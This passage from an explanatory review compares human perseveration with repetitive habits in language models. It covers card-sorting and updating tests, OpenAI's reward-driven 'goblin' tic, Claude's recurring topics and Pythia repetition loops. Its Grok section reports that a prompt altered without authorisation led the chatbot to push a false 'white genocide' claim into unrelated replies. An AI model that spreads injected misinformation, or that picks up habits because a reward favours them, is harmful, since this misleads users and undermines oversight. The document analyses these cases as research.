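|---|---|---|---|
| List A, correct on second attempt | 12.3 | 11.0 | 0.56 |
| List B, correct on first attempt | 5.5 | 5.7 | No reliable difference |
| List B, intrusions on first attempt | 3.3 | 5.5 | 0.67 |
| List B, correct on second attempt | 9.9 | 8.3 | 0.64 |
| List B, intrusions on second attempt | 2.3 | 4.4 | 0.82 |

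The effect size d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores. A d of 0.82 is large, but the groups still overlap considerably. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the positive group will make more intrusions than a randomly chosen person from the negative group about 72% of the time, which is far too uncertain to diagnose anyone from this score alone.

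On the first attempt at list B, both groups recalled about the same number of correct words, but the positive group made two more intrusions on average. A clinician who counted only correct answers would have missed this difference.

People in the positive group were also older, had lower general cognitive scores and had learned list A less well. When the researchers adjusted for all three, the differences in correct answers were no longer statistically significant, but the differences in intrusions still were (p = 0.035 on the first attempt and 0.006 on the second). Intrusions therefore seem to reflect something more specific than poor learning.

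Curiel Cid and colleagues attribute the intrusions to poor self-monitoring and a failure to inhibit old answers. They didn't measure either, and people may instead have forgotten which list a word came from. Asking people afterwards to assign each word to a list would help distinguish these explanations. If someone gave "violin", a list A word, when recalling list B but later assigns it to list A, they still have the information needed to reject it, whereas someone who assigns it to list B has lost track of its source.

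### Returning to an earlier subcategory

In a verbal fluency test, people name as many members of a category, such as animals, as they can without repeating any. Their answers usually come in clusters, so someone might list pets, switch to farm animals and then return to pets.

Dubey, Basu and Ghosh (2025), in *Perseverations and switching during a semantic verbal fluency task*, tested 30 people with amnestic mild cognitive impairment, 30 with Alzheimer's disease and 60 healthy people. They looked at what came before each person's first repeated word. In all three groups, repeats were associated with returning to an earlier subcategory. People with mild impairment repeated a word after fewer switches and returns than healthy people did, and people with Alzheimer's disease did so after even fewer.

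The result suggests that repetition depends on more than distance from the original word. A person may say "dog", name ten farm animals and then say "dog" again because thinking of pets has brought the word back. Hepner and Nozari found something similar in picture naming, where related words returned after much longer lags than unrelated ones.

However, people who return to pets have more chances to repeat one. If they have already named six of the ten pets they can easily think of, most of the words that come to mind will be repeats. A better comparison would divide the number of repeats by the number of words people had a chance to repeat. Dubey and colleagues reported the study in a short conference abstract that doesn't mention this adjustment.

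### Card sorting in language models

Researchers usually give a model the card test in one long conversation. The model chooses a key card, the software replies that the choice was right or wrong, and the next card follows. The earlier cards and replies stay in the context, so the model doesn't have to remember them as a patient would. It still has to infer the current rule from them.

In *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility*, Hao, Alexandre and Yu (2025) gave a 64-card version to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They presented the cards as images or written descriptions and asked the models to answer at once or reason step by step. Each model took the test ten times in each condition. The table shows the average number of completed runs of ten correct answers. Thirty healthy people averaged 4.7.

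| | Immediate answer, images | Immediate answer, text | Step by step, images | Step by step, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.2 | 0.3 | 2.5 | 4.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.1 | 0.5 | 4.8 | 5.0 |

The same model could therefore look severely impaired or fully normal depending on the instructions. One explanation is that writing out the reasoning puts the current rule into the text, where the model can use it for the next choice. Another is that the models recognised a famous test, so Hao and colleagues replaced the cards with invented planetary systems that varied in orbit, atmosphere and number of moons. The results were similar, so the models probably hadn't just memorised the card test.

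The number of perseverative errors was less informative. Claude made the fewest, 3.1 on average, when answering immediately from images, but it had hardly ever found a rule in that condition, so it had little chance to keep one too long. When reasoning from text, it made 6.3 but completed five runs. Hao and colleagues count any choice that follows the previous rule as perseverative, including the first one after an unannounced change. Even an ideal player would usually make about five such errors over five changes, so 6.3 is close to the minimum.

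*Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025), by contrast, found that every model it tested was much less accurate than people. People made fewer perseverative errors as they gained experience with a new rule, but the models did not. The models' accuracy also declined as the conversation grew longer. Failing to detect the rule change would produce this pattern, but so would losing track of the task altogether.

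More recent models do better. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, tested ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 11 people. In their version, the rule changes after five correct answers in a row. Each completed rule scores 5/g, where g is the number of choices the player needed to complete it, and an unfinished rule scores zero. A player who makes one mistake after each change and then gets five right scores 5/6, or 0.83. People averaged 0.78 without a record of their earlier choices and 0.84 with one.

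The best models matched or exceeded the human range with written descriptions. Weaker models had more trouble with images. Most of their errors came after they had found the right rule, when they drifted away from it or went back to a rule that the feedback had already excluded. Haznitrama and colleagues count a return to any excluded rule as perseverative, even if it was never the correct one, so their error rates aren't comparable with those of Hao and colleagues.

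Poor vision may explain part of the trouble with images, because a model that misreads a blue circle as green can make a wrong choice even when it is applying the right rule. In another of their tests, models had to search a grid of boxes for hidden tokens without reopening boxes known to be empty. On the harder version, GPT-5 scored 0.63 with images alone and 0.99 with images and text. The text added no information about the boxes, so GPT-5 could evidently handle the search once it had the information in a form it could use.

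Haznitrama and colleagues also gave the models automatic notes that restated the current guess about the rule and the recent feedback. Scores on the hardest image version of card sorting rose, but the improvement was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.052). This weakly supports the idea that models do better when the current rule is written down.

By early 2026, the written card test was no longer difficult for the best models. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and these need testing before anyone assumes they share the failures of older models.

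Card sorting can't reveal every failure to adapt. If a user changes one condition in a famous riddle, a model may give the usual answer in its first reply. No earlier rule in the conversation could have caused this mistake, so it is closer to a habit from training, and a model that passes the card test could still make it. Even two tests of switching within a conversation may measure different abilities. Across the ten models, card-sorting scores correlated at only 0.24 with scores on a test that changes the task partway through a conversation, though ten models are too few for a precise estimate.

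### Old values that return

In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) gave models a task closer to the LASSI-L. The model reads a stream of updates, such as "tools: plunger", "tools: ruler" and "tools: hammer", mixed with updates to other categories. It then has to give the latest value for each category. The correct answer for tools is "hammer", and every earlier tool is a possible intrusion.

In the main experiment, 46 categories each received between 3 and 400 updates. Accuracy fell roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of updates:

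accuracy ≈ α − β log(n)

Here n is the number of updates per category, and α and β differ between models. Each doubling of n therefore lowers a model's score by about the same number of percentage points. If a model scored 90% with 10 updates and 75% with 20, for example, we would expect about 60% with 40. Larger models declined more slowly, but the maximum length of text a model could accept had no significant effect.

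When models answered wrongly after few updates, they usually gave a value from just before the correct one, much as patients often repeat a recent word. With more updates, the errors came from further back, which is partly to be expected because a longer stream contains more distant values. With the most updates, models often gave values that had never appeared, along with some of the earliest ones.

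Longer streams also contain more text, which could itself reduce accuracy. To check this, Wang and Sun kept the stream the same length and varied how many of the 46 categories they asked about. Llama 4 Maverick was almost perfect when it had to report two categories but scored below 5% when it had to report all 46. Neither the text length nor the number of old values in each category changed, so the drop may come from having to give many answers at once. A more direct test would keep the number of questions fixed and replace the old values with words from categories that the model doesn't have to report.

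When Wang and Sun told the models to forget all earlier updates to a category, accuracy at 100 updates rose by less than ten percentage points. Many of the remaining errors were values from just before the instruction. Imitating a finished conversation worked much better. Partway through the stream, the researchers added a question about the current values, a made-up answer and a new request from the user. With this break, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well with 150 updates as it had previously done with 30 to 45.

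A person who could write notes would cross out each old value as a new one arrived. Step-by-step reasoning might let a model do something similar, but it helped in only one of the four pairs of models that Wang and Sun compared, whereas it helped greatly in card sorting. The amount of material may explain the difference, because 46 categories with 100 updates each produce 4,600 values, while the card test has one current rule. Some reasoning models also reached their output limit before finishing.

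Wang and Sun completed their experiments in May 2025, so the figures don't describe the best models of late 2026. A retest should record whether the model can run code. A short program that overwrites each old value would solve the task, but that wouldn't show that the model had become less prone to interference when reading.

The comparison with the LASSI-L is also incomplete, because Wang and Sun gave the final values only once. To test for a failure to recover, a researcher could give the final values a second time and see whether the old ones still intrude. The second presentation should be as far from the question as the original was, or any improvement might come from the right answer being more recent.

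### Did the model miss the change?

A model that keeps using an old rule may not have registered that the rule changed, or it may have registered the change and continued anyway. Wang and Sun found some evidence for the second possibility in the updating task. When they asked models where the answer would be, the models correctly answered that it was at the end of the stream, but their accuracy didn't improve. Similarly, Luria's patient V. V. could say that she had to tap two beats while tapping many more.

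The resemblance may be superficial. A model can work out from the instructions that the latest value comes last and still not identify "hammer" as the latest tool. Researchers need to ask the model about the particular item it gets wrong.

In card sorting, researchers could copy the conversation just after the software returns "wrong". They would ask the model in the copy which rules are still possible, and present the next card in the original. The question is kept out of the original because writing an answer could itself help the model choose correctly. In a second manipulation, they would tell the model that the rule has changed without giving the new one.

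| Manipulation | If the model missed the change | If it registered the change but kept the old rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ask in a copy of the conversation which rules are possible | It includes the old rule | It excludes the old rule |
| Announce that the rule has changed | Perseverative errors fall sharply | Perseverative errors continue |

The announcement needs a control, such as a neutral message of the same length, because any interruption might help. Researchers should also describe the cards in text and check that the language model can follow the new rule in a fresh conversation. Otherwise they could mistake poor vision or an inability to use the rule for perseveration. Fitting the learning model of Gläscher and colleagues to the choices could measure how quickly the language model abandons a rule, but low sensitivity to the feedback "wrong" would be as ambiguous as it is in a patient.

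For the updating task, researchers could borrow Buckingham's test of DW, who kept calling a toothbrush "pepper" but accepted the right word when he heard it. If a model wrongly answers "ruler", they could return to the point before that answer and ask whether the latest tool is "ruler" or "hammer". A model that reliably chooses "hammer" has the information but fails to use it when it has to produce the answer itself. A model that chooses each about equally often probably never separated the current value from the old one.

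## Recurring topics in deployed language models

In card sorting and the updating task, researchers supply the old material, so they know what an unwanted return to it would look like. With a deployed chatbot, they usually start from complaints and have to work out from the records what is recurring, where, and when it began. The best-documented case is OpenAI's investigation into why its models kept mentioning goblins.

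### The goblin investigation

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that it was overfamiliar. OpenAI searched the model's answers for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked that the search include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

A rise of 175% makes a word 2.75 times as common as before. OpenAI doesn't give the underlying rate, so the word "goblin" may still have been very rare. The company didn't find the figures especially alarming at the time. But longer answers can't fully explain the increases, because they would have made both words more frequent by about the same proportion.

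GPT-5.4 brought a bigger increase, and this time OpenAI looked at where the goblins were. Answers written with the "Nerdy" personality made up only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions. Dividing each group's share of mentions by its share of responses gives the relative rate:

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 26.7 / 0.34 ≈ 78

Answers in the Nerdy personality therefore mentioned goblins, on average, about 78 times as often as other answers. OpenAI argued that a trend picked up from the internet would have spread more evenly across personalities. That's reasonable, but users chose the personality themselves, and people who want a nerdy chatbot may talk more about fantasy games. This could explain some of the 78-fold difference, though it is unlikely to explain all of it.

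OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. If the users who had chosen it then saw goblins mentioned at the same rate as everyone else, total mentions should have fallen to about 34% of their previous level (33.3 / 97.5) without any change to the model's weights. Mentions did fall in GPT-5.4 Thinking, and OpenAI attributes the drop to the retirement. But they rose again with GPT-5.5, which never had the Nerdy personality, so by then the habit no longer depended on the prompt.

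### The reward and its spread

OpenAI suspected that training its models to follow personality instructions had led them to mention goblins and gremlins repeatedly. It used its coding tool, Codex, to compare answers the model wrote to the same task during reinforcement learning, with and without the word "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score answers containing either word higher, and did so in 76.2% of the datasets.

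Comparing answers to the same task is a good precaution, because answers about folklore will mention goblins more often than answers about tax and may also be scored differently. Two answers to the same task can still differ in many ways. Perhaps the goblin answers were more playful throughout and scored higher for that reason. Changing "goblin" to "bug" in an otherwise identical answer and scoring it again would show whether the word itself affected the score. OpenAI's account doesn't include such a test or say how much higher the goblin answers scored. The distinction may have made little difference to the model's habits, because if goblins kept appearing in high-scoring answers, training would have made them more common whether or not they had raised the score.

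The reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, so it didn't explain why the model mentioned goblins without that prompt. OpenAI tracked goblin mentions during training with and without the prompt, and they rose by nearly the same relative proportion in both cases.

The softmax formula suggests one simple way for this to happen. Suppose training adds an amount δ to the score of the token "goblin" whatever the prompt. As long as the word remains rare, its probability changes to roughly

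new p ≈ e^δ × old p

With δ = 1.6, the probability rises about fivefold everywhere. In an invented example, the share of answers mentioning goblins might rise from 2% to 10% among Nerdy answers and from 0.03% to 0.15% among the rest. The ratio between the two groups doesn't change. Strong clustering is therefore weak evidence that a habit is confined to the cluster. OpenAI didn't test this explanation, and other changes to the weights could produce the same result.

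The habit could also pass from one round of training to the next. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which rewarded answers mentioned goblins, the model began mentioning goblins more often, and some of its answers then became examples for supervised fine-tuning. A model can learn the habit by imitating those examples, even if it is never rewarded for mentioning goblins. When OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin".

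The best-supported parts of this account are the clustering, the reward's bias and the parallel rise, which OpenAI measured directly. OpenAI also found examples mentioning goblins in the fine-tuning data, but it doesn't say how much they contributed to GPT-5.5's frequent mentions of goblins. To find out, it would have to train the same model with and without those examples.

The remedy can't settle the matter either, because OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data at the same time. If a later model mentions goblins less often, either change could be responsible. Both changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI instead instructed Codex not to mention goblins and other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Because this instruction hides the habit, Codex's answers are now poor evidence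 about the weights.

It is still unclear whether the remedy worked. OpenAI's figures end with GPT-5.5, and the company has since released several newer models. *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li et al., 2026) reviewed the evidence on models available up to 1 October 2026, including GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, and found few comparable measurements for the newest releases. In September OpenAI published examples of improved wording in two GPT-6 models, but the company chose the examples itself, and they don't show how often the problem occurs.

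### Mark Fisher and Thomas Nagel

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave access only to selected partners. Because the public couldn't try the model, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on its testing, includes the impressions of staff who had used it. Mark Fisher, a British cultural theorist, came up in several unrelated conversations about philosophy. When someone asked for more about him, the model gave replies such as "I was hoping you'd ask about Fisher." The American philosopher Thomas Nagel also came up repeatedly, and staff noticed that the model often used the expressions "wedge" and "belt and suspenders".

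There are no counts, so "several" conversations could be three out of ten or three out of ten thousand, and Anthropic warns that these impressions may not hold in other settings. The evidence establishes that Fisher came up more than once without an obvious reason, but not that he came up more often than he would in comparable conversations with a well-read person or another model. The remark about hoping for the question is also weak evidence, because the model produced it only after someone had asked.

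The model's reference to Nagel is easier to defend as apt. The model mentioned his 1974 essay "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?" when explaining why it would rather design an artwork about an animal's sensory world than a cheap water filter. The essay is about the experience of a creature whose senses differ from ours, and many philosophers would also have mentioned it in that context.

Anthropic also has some evidence from the model's internal activity. It trained an earlier version of Mythos Preview to describe the activity at a single token in words, and calls this tool an activation verbalizer. During discussions of consciousness, the descriptions sometimes mentioned Nagel. Anthropic acknowledges that the descriptions can contain made-up details, but it regards repeated mentions of a concept, especially across several tokens, as solid evidence that the activity represents that concept.

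Even a perfectly accurate reading would not show a fixation here, because a model that knows the literature on consciousness should represent Nagel while discussing it. Representing him during a conversation about plumbing, or far more often than equally relevant philosophers of mind, would be much stronger evidence of fixation. The card gives no internal reading for Fisher, whose appearances are harder to explain.

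In *Claude Mythos is particularly fond of Mark Fisher and Thomas Nagel*, Carrigan (2026) asked whether anyone had a plausible explanation for this fondness but didn't offer one. An investigation of another habit in Anthropic's card suggests one way to look for an explanation. The model often said, at excessive length, that it was uncertain about its own experience. Anthropic used influence functions, which estimate how much each training example contributed to an answer, and often found training data about that uncertainty. The same method might show whether particular texts led to the mentions of Fisher.

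In the other investigation, Anthropic examined which tasks the model preferred. Inventing a language ranked surprisingly high. Anthropic then varied the task and found that inventing a system of music, mathematics or ecology was just as attractive to the model, while inventing a simple list of words was much less so. The model probably preferred complex, novel problems rather than languages in particular. Mentions of Fisher could likewise reflect a broader preference, such as one for a style of cultural criticism. To check, staff could ask questions that suit that style but don't particularly invite mention of Fisher, and tally which other writers the model mentions.

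Anthropic's card also reports a behaviour that looks more like clinical perseveration. In a small fraction of training transcripts, the model wrote a different word from the one its reasoning called for, noted the mistake and then made it again, sometimes many times. Anthropic calls this "answer thrashing" and says that the model usually recovered. The behaviour closely resembles DW's when DW said "pepper", realised that it was wrong and said it again, but the causes may be quite different.

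### Grok and the altered prompt

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers posts on the social network X. On 14 May 2025 it began bringing up the false claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. SpaceDaily reports that when a user asked how many times HBO had changed its name, Grok answered briefly and then moved on to South Africa. It did the same with a question about a baseball player's salary, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. Within a few hours Grok had stopped raising the topic and many of the replies had been deleted.

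xAI gave its explanation late the next day. Someone had altered the bot's prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 on the morning of the 14th, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company said it had reversed the change, and that whoever made it had got round the usual review, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports.

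The timing supports this. A topic that appears in all kinds of conversations within a day and disappears within hours is much more likely to come from an instruction than from gradual training. Timing can't prove it, because a company can swap a model's weights in a few hours too. We mostly depend on xAI's word that the prompt was changed. The company didn't say who had changed it, and heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* found no trace of the change in the versions of the prompt that xAI later published.

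Grok also told one user that its creators had instructed it to address the subject. *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* quotes Grok's version of the instruction, which included the words "even if the query is unrelated", and rightly treats it as unreliable. Grok could have been copying its prompt or composing a plausible instruction to fit the user's question, and only the original prompt would show which.

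This case is still simpler than the goblins. If xAI's account is right, removing the instruction stopped the behaviour without retraining. But a prompt can bring out only what the weights can produce. In July 2025 Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler", and xAI again removed a directive from its prompt. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, said in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that he wasn't surprised, because language models begin by training on unfiltered text from the internet. In his view, the altered prompt encouraged the model to reproduce toxic material it had already learned.

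### Two Claudes in conversation

A topic can also develop over the course of a conversation. In *Claude Finds God*, Sam Bowman and Kyle Fish of Anthropic describe connecting copies of Claude to one another with very open instructions. Nearly all the conversations in Fish's experiments turned almost at once to consciousness and philosophy, then to extravagant thanks, and finally to a "spiritual bliss" of mantras and spiral emojis. Conversations that ran long enough faded into near silence, with perhaps a single candle emoji after many empty turns.

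Conversations between two copies of Claude, particularly Claude Opus 4, usually turned to spiritual topics, even without a spiritual prompt. The copies could start on another subject, reach a natural stopping point, begin thanking each other and then turn to spirituality. A prompt that steered them elsewhere could prevent this. However, the copies didn't simply amplify whatever they were given. Bowman tried to start conversations in the style of some apocalyptic prophecies that other people's Claudes had produced, but got almost no such prophecies.

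The cause is a matter of conjecture. One explanation, from the writer Scott Alexander, is a feedback loop. Each copy is slightly inclined to be warm and curious, the other copy reflects this back, and the inclination grows. A small effect is enough. If each turn strengthened the tendency by 10%, then after 50 turns it would be

1.1⁵⁰ ≈ 117

times as strong as at the start. Bowman thinks this is about right.

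The conversations, though, moved from consciousness to bliss and then to silence. Fish points out that a loop of this kind should have led to ever deeper talk of consciousness. Perhaps each stage prepares the next, since two speakers who have agreed about everything and thanked each other at length have little left to say. Feedback could then still explain the conversations, but the explanation would be harder to test. Bowman and Fish say they are very uncertain about the causes.

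Anthropic later repeated the experiment with a range of models, running 200 conversations of 30 turns with each. These were some of the common endings:

| Model | Ending | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Affirmations in capitals, infinity symbols, celebratory emojis | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Exchanges of single emojis | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Exchanges of single emojis | 57% |
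| Claude Mythos Preview | Coherent but circular talk about being unable to end the conversation | 55% |

The blissful ending disappeared from the 4.5 generation onwards. Conversations were also less often about consciousness, which was the main topic in 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations and in fewer than 5% of those between copies of Opus 4.6 or Mythos Preview.

The tendency to get stuck persisted across successive models. This suggests that two copies of a model talking without a task will often drift into repetition, and that the model's training influences what they repeat. The comparison doesn't show which part of the training is responsible, because successive models differ in their training data, Anthropic's fine-tuning and much else. An experiment on a single model would better show how the conversation itself contributes. Researchers could interrupt two copies while they are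 thanking each other, replace the last ten turns with a dull exchange about train times, and see whether they start thanking each other again.

### Telling a tic from an apt use

In all these cases, somebody had to judge that the topic didn't belong. That was easy with Grok and the baseball player, but it is harder with an ordinary word. OpenAI found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate, so a simple count can mislead.

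Wu and colleagues propose counting twice. The first measure is the share of answers that contain an expression, and the second is the share in which at least one use of it is unwarranted:

I = answers containing the expression / all answers

U = answers containing an unwarranted use / all answers

Suppose that out of 10,000 answers, 40 mention frogs and 20 mention goblins, and that four of the frog mentions and 18 of the goblin mentions are out of place. Frogs are mentioned twice as often as goblins (0.4% of answers against 0.2%), but goblins are mentioned out of place 4.5 times as often as frogs (0.18% against 0.04%). People often count only total mentions, presumably because someone has to read the answers to judge which mentions are out of place.

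A count also needs to be compared with counts from text that has a similar purpose and audience. Goblins in a code review would seem infrequent compared with those in children's stories, while almost any metaphor would seem excessive compared with legal contracts. The best comparison for Roth's "classic little goblin" would be programmers' explanations of flaws to one another, or an earlier model's answers to the same requests. Length also matters, because a longer answer is more likely to contain any given word.

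Wu and colleagues also recommend looking for suspicious expressions in one sample and testing them in another, since any large collection of text will contain some words that are unusually common by chance. OpenAI's first check on the goblins came close to this, as the suspicion came from one researcher's conversations and the test used ChatGPT's records. Wu and colleagues further advise recording exactly which model produced each answer. In September 2026 the Chinese company Xiaomi replaced its MiMo-V2.6-Pro with a version less prone to repeating its actions, without changing the name. Anyone who compared answers from before and after the replacement, assuming they came from the same model, would have misidentified the cause of any difference.

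### A Mandarin construction traced through training

The most careful study of apt and unneeded uses concerns a phrase rather than a topic. Readers often complain that chatbots write "it's not X, it's Y" when nobody had suggested X. *Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, 2026) examined a similar Mandarin construction, *bushi X, ershi Y*, in 5,285 answers from five commercial models.

The models used it between 2.38 and 8.68 times per 10,000 Chinese characters, or 2.5 to 9.2 times as often as a collection of human writing, where the rate was 0.942. The human rate is imprecise because it rests on only 38 uses. Those came from medical advice, examination answers, student essays and other texts that weren't written in response to the models' prompts. The human rate also depends on how the texts are weighted. It is 0.942 when four kinds of writing count equally, but 0.664 when all the text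 is pooled.

Peng and colleagues asked a fixed series of questions to judge whether each use of "not X, but Y" was apt. They first asked whether the sentence said something false or attributed to someone a view they didn't hold. If it did, the use was defective. Otherwise, they asked whether anything in the context made X worth rejecting and whether rejecting it added anything. If either answer was no, the use was optional, meaning correct but unneeded. In their example, "the bottleneck is not the CPU, but disk I/O" is useful to someone who has just upgraded the processor without success, but unneeded if nobody had mentioned the processor or the answer had already ruled it out.

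| | Models (307 uses) | People (33 uses) |
|---|---|---|
| Apt | 45.9% | 63.6% |
| Correct but unneeded | 52.8% | 33.3% |
| Defective | 1.3% | 3.0% |

The models' uses of "not X" were seldom wrong, but about half were unnecessary. If these samples are representative, combining them with the overall rates suggests that the models used "not X" unnecessarily about 4 to 15 times as often as people did, and that even their apt uses were about 2 to 7 times as frequent. These figures are rough, particularly because there were so few human uses to classify.

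Peng and colleagues then tested whether reward models were a source of the habit. They edited one sentence in each answer, changing "not X, but Y" to "Y, not X" or just "Y". Where the construction was unneeded, three of five publicly available reward models still scored the original higher than "Y, not X" in 68% to 77% of the comparisons that weren't ties. A fourth had a weaker preference for the original, and the fifth favoured the reordered version. The first three still favoured the original when the researchers compared only versions with the same scores for general quality.

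They also asked two language models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, to judge pairs of versions. Both tended to prefer the version that kept "not X", Claude more than GPT, and neither preference was stronger when the context called for the phrase. One judge called a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi "slightly odd logically" but preferred it because it read smoothly. Awkwardly, Claude Sonnet 5.5 also supplied the labels for apt and unneeded uses, which the researchers then audited. A model may do better when it works through explicit questions than when it chooses the version it prefers, but the labels would be more convincing if people had assigned them in the first place.

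The goblin audit did not use this editing method. Because the two versions differ in only one sentence, any difference in score must come from that sentence. But OpenAI examined the actual reward used to train its models, whereas Peng and colleagues had to use public reward models, which may differ from those used to train the five commercial systems.

In all five families of open models examined, the construction was more frequent after supervised fine-tuning than before. Its frequency rose again in the two families that were trained further on people's or models' preferences between pairs of answers. In the public data for that stage, the preferred answers were also more likely to contain the construction than the rejected ones, by 14.7% in one dataset and 26.5% in the other.

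This fits the idea that training spreads a phrase by rewarding it, but ten of the twelve open models used the construction less than 0.5 times per 10,000 characters, well below the human rate. Fine-tuning had raised the frequency only slightly, from a very low level. Something else must account for the much higher rates in the commercial models, perhaps stronger optimisation or the reuse of model-written text. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence on training is observational and propose retraining a model with matched edits to its preference data. The same experiment would settle how much the goblin reward contributed.

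### What usage records can show

Usage records show how common a habit is and where it clusters. OpenAI split its records by personality, but splitting them by position in the conversation would also be useful. If the model mentions goblins as often in first replies as in tenth replies, that fits the pattern of global perseveration. If one mention makes another more likely later in the same conversation, the earlier mention may be prompting the later one, or the user may have been writing about goblins all along. Deleting the first mention from the conversation and having the model answer again would separate these two explanations, whereas shuffling answers among different conversations, as Cohen and Dehaene shuffled naming trials, would not.

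Records also show when a habit starts and stops, which helps narrow down its cause. Grok's topic came and went within a day, as one would expect from a change to the prompt. Mentions of goblins increased from one model release to the next, which suggests the cause was in the weights. The Claudes' blissful talk built up over many turns, which suggests the cause was in the context. Timing can be harder to interpret when a company changes the prompt and the weights on the same day, and outsiders may not hear about either change.

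Two models could mention goblins equally often, with the same 78-fold clustering under a nerdy prompt, for different internal reasons. In one, training may have strengthened a general playfulness that tends to bring creatures with it, while in the other it may have raised the scores of "goblin" and a few other words separately. In OpenAI's data, a whole family of creature words became tics, which makes the first explanation attractive, but a reward could also have favoured each word separately. Because both models would leave the same records, researchers have to intervene in the model's internal activity to tell them apart, for instance by steering it away from playfulness and checking whether the goblins disappear too.

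## Experiments on the internal causes of repetition and fixation

Identical outputs can come from different processes inside one model, as Mahaut and Franzon showed with Pythia. They made the model repeat exactly the same phrases after two kinds of prompt, then compared its probabilities, attention heads and response to random sampling between the two cases. They studied repetition loops, which are easier to work with than a fixation on goblins because a program can recognise a loop without judging whether a word is apt.

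### Two prompts for one loop

Mahaut and Franzon gave Pythia 16,000 sentence openings, each 50 characters long. With greedy decoding, 82% of them led to repetition in the 1.4-billion-parameter version, which provided the main results. The researchers kept these openings as "natural" prompts. If the model wrote other text before it began to loop, they added that text to the prompt so that the loop would start at once.

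For the second kind of prompt, they dropped the opening and presented the repeated phrase twice. One repeats a sentence about ruthenium and iridium catalysts. They call this the in-context learning condition, because the model can pick up the pattern from examples in its context. "Copied" is a shorter name for these prompts. All of them produced loops too. Both prompts in a pair led to the same words, so the words couldn't explain a difference in the model's internal activity.

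The model's confidence did differ. Mahaut and Franzon measured the probability of each token in the loop and averaged it over each repetition, or cycle, for ten cycles. They also measured entropy, which shows how widely the model spreads its probability:

H = −Σ_i p_i log₂ p_i

If four tokens are equally likely, H is 2. If one has a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, H is about 0.24.

After natural prompts, the probability was high and the entropy low from the start. After copied prompts, the probability started much lower and rose steeply, while the entropy dropped quickly after the second cycle. By the later cycles, the probability was close to 1 in both conditions.

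The way the researchers built the prompts partly explains the early gap. Greedy decoding had picked the repeated phrase as the most likely continuation of the natural prompt, so its tokens were bound to be fairly probable there. The copied prompt removes that context, so nothing before the phrase's first appearance makes it likely. The steep rise that follows is more informative because it shows how much a second copy changes the model's predictions.

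### Shared heads and separate heads

Mahaut and Franzon next asked which attention heads favoured continuing the loop. They trained a simple conversion that turns each head's output, Z, into a score for every token. They then compared the token that would continue the loop, c, with the likeliest token that would break it, n:

contrast = softmax(Z W_c − Z W_n)

W_c and W_n are the parts of the model's output matrix that give the scores for those two tokens. A positive contrast means the head favours continuing the loop, and a negative one means it favours breaking out. The printed formula can't be exactly the one used, because a softmax never gives a negative number and the reported contrasts go as low as −0.18. The sign is still easy to interpret, but the exact sizes need some caution.

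Four of the heads illustrate the pattern. L4H4 means head 4 in layer 4.

| Head | Natural prompts | Copied prompts |
|---|---|---|
| L4H4 | Jumps at cycle 2, then declines | Stays high, at about 0.15 |
| L9H9 | Jumps at cycle 2, then declines slowly | Declines quickly and ends below 0 |
| L8H12 | Settles at about 0.15 | Negative |
| L10H2 | Never exceeds 0.05 | Reaches about 0.15 |

L4H4 and L9H9 promoted both kinds of loop, while L8H12 and L10H2 each promoted only one. Nearly all the remaining heads promoted the loop slightly after natural prompts, but after copied prompts most had almost no effect and a few worked against the loop, more strongly with each cycle.

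The jump at cycle 2 suggests how the two processes may interact. By then a natural loop has put two copies of the phrase into the context, as a copied prompt does from the start. Mahaut and Franzon therefore suggest that a natural loop starts through its own process and then also triggers the copying process. If so, an investigator who examines only the tenth repetition may find what keeps the loop going but miss what started it.

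The evidence for separate processes is still correlational, because the researchers read the heads' outputs but didn't switch any heads off. They also trained the conversion to predict the model's final choice, so a head could score highly because its output correlates with that choice, even if it doesn't contribute to it. Ablation would be a better test. Suppose switching off L8H12 stopped natural loops but not copied ones, and switching off L10H2 did the opposite. This would be a double dissociation, which is much harder than a single dissociation to explain as a difference in task difficulty.

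The pattern also varied with model size. The smallest Pythia model, with 70 million weights, looped after 98.9% of natural openings and relied heavily on the same two heads in both conditions. The largest, with 6.9 billion, looped after 83.1% and resembled the mid-sized model more closely. However, the researchers ran it at reduced numerical precision, which may have affected the results. They tested the smallest and largest models on only 1,000 openings each.

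### What random sampling changes

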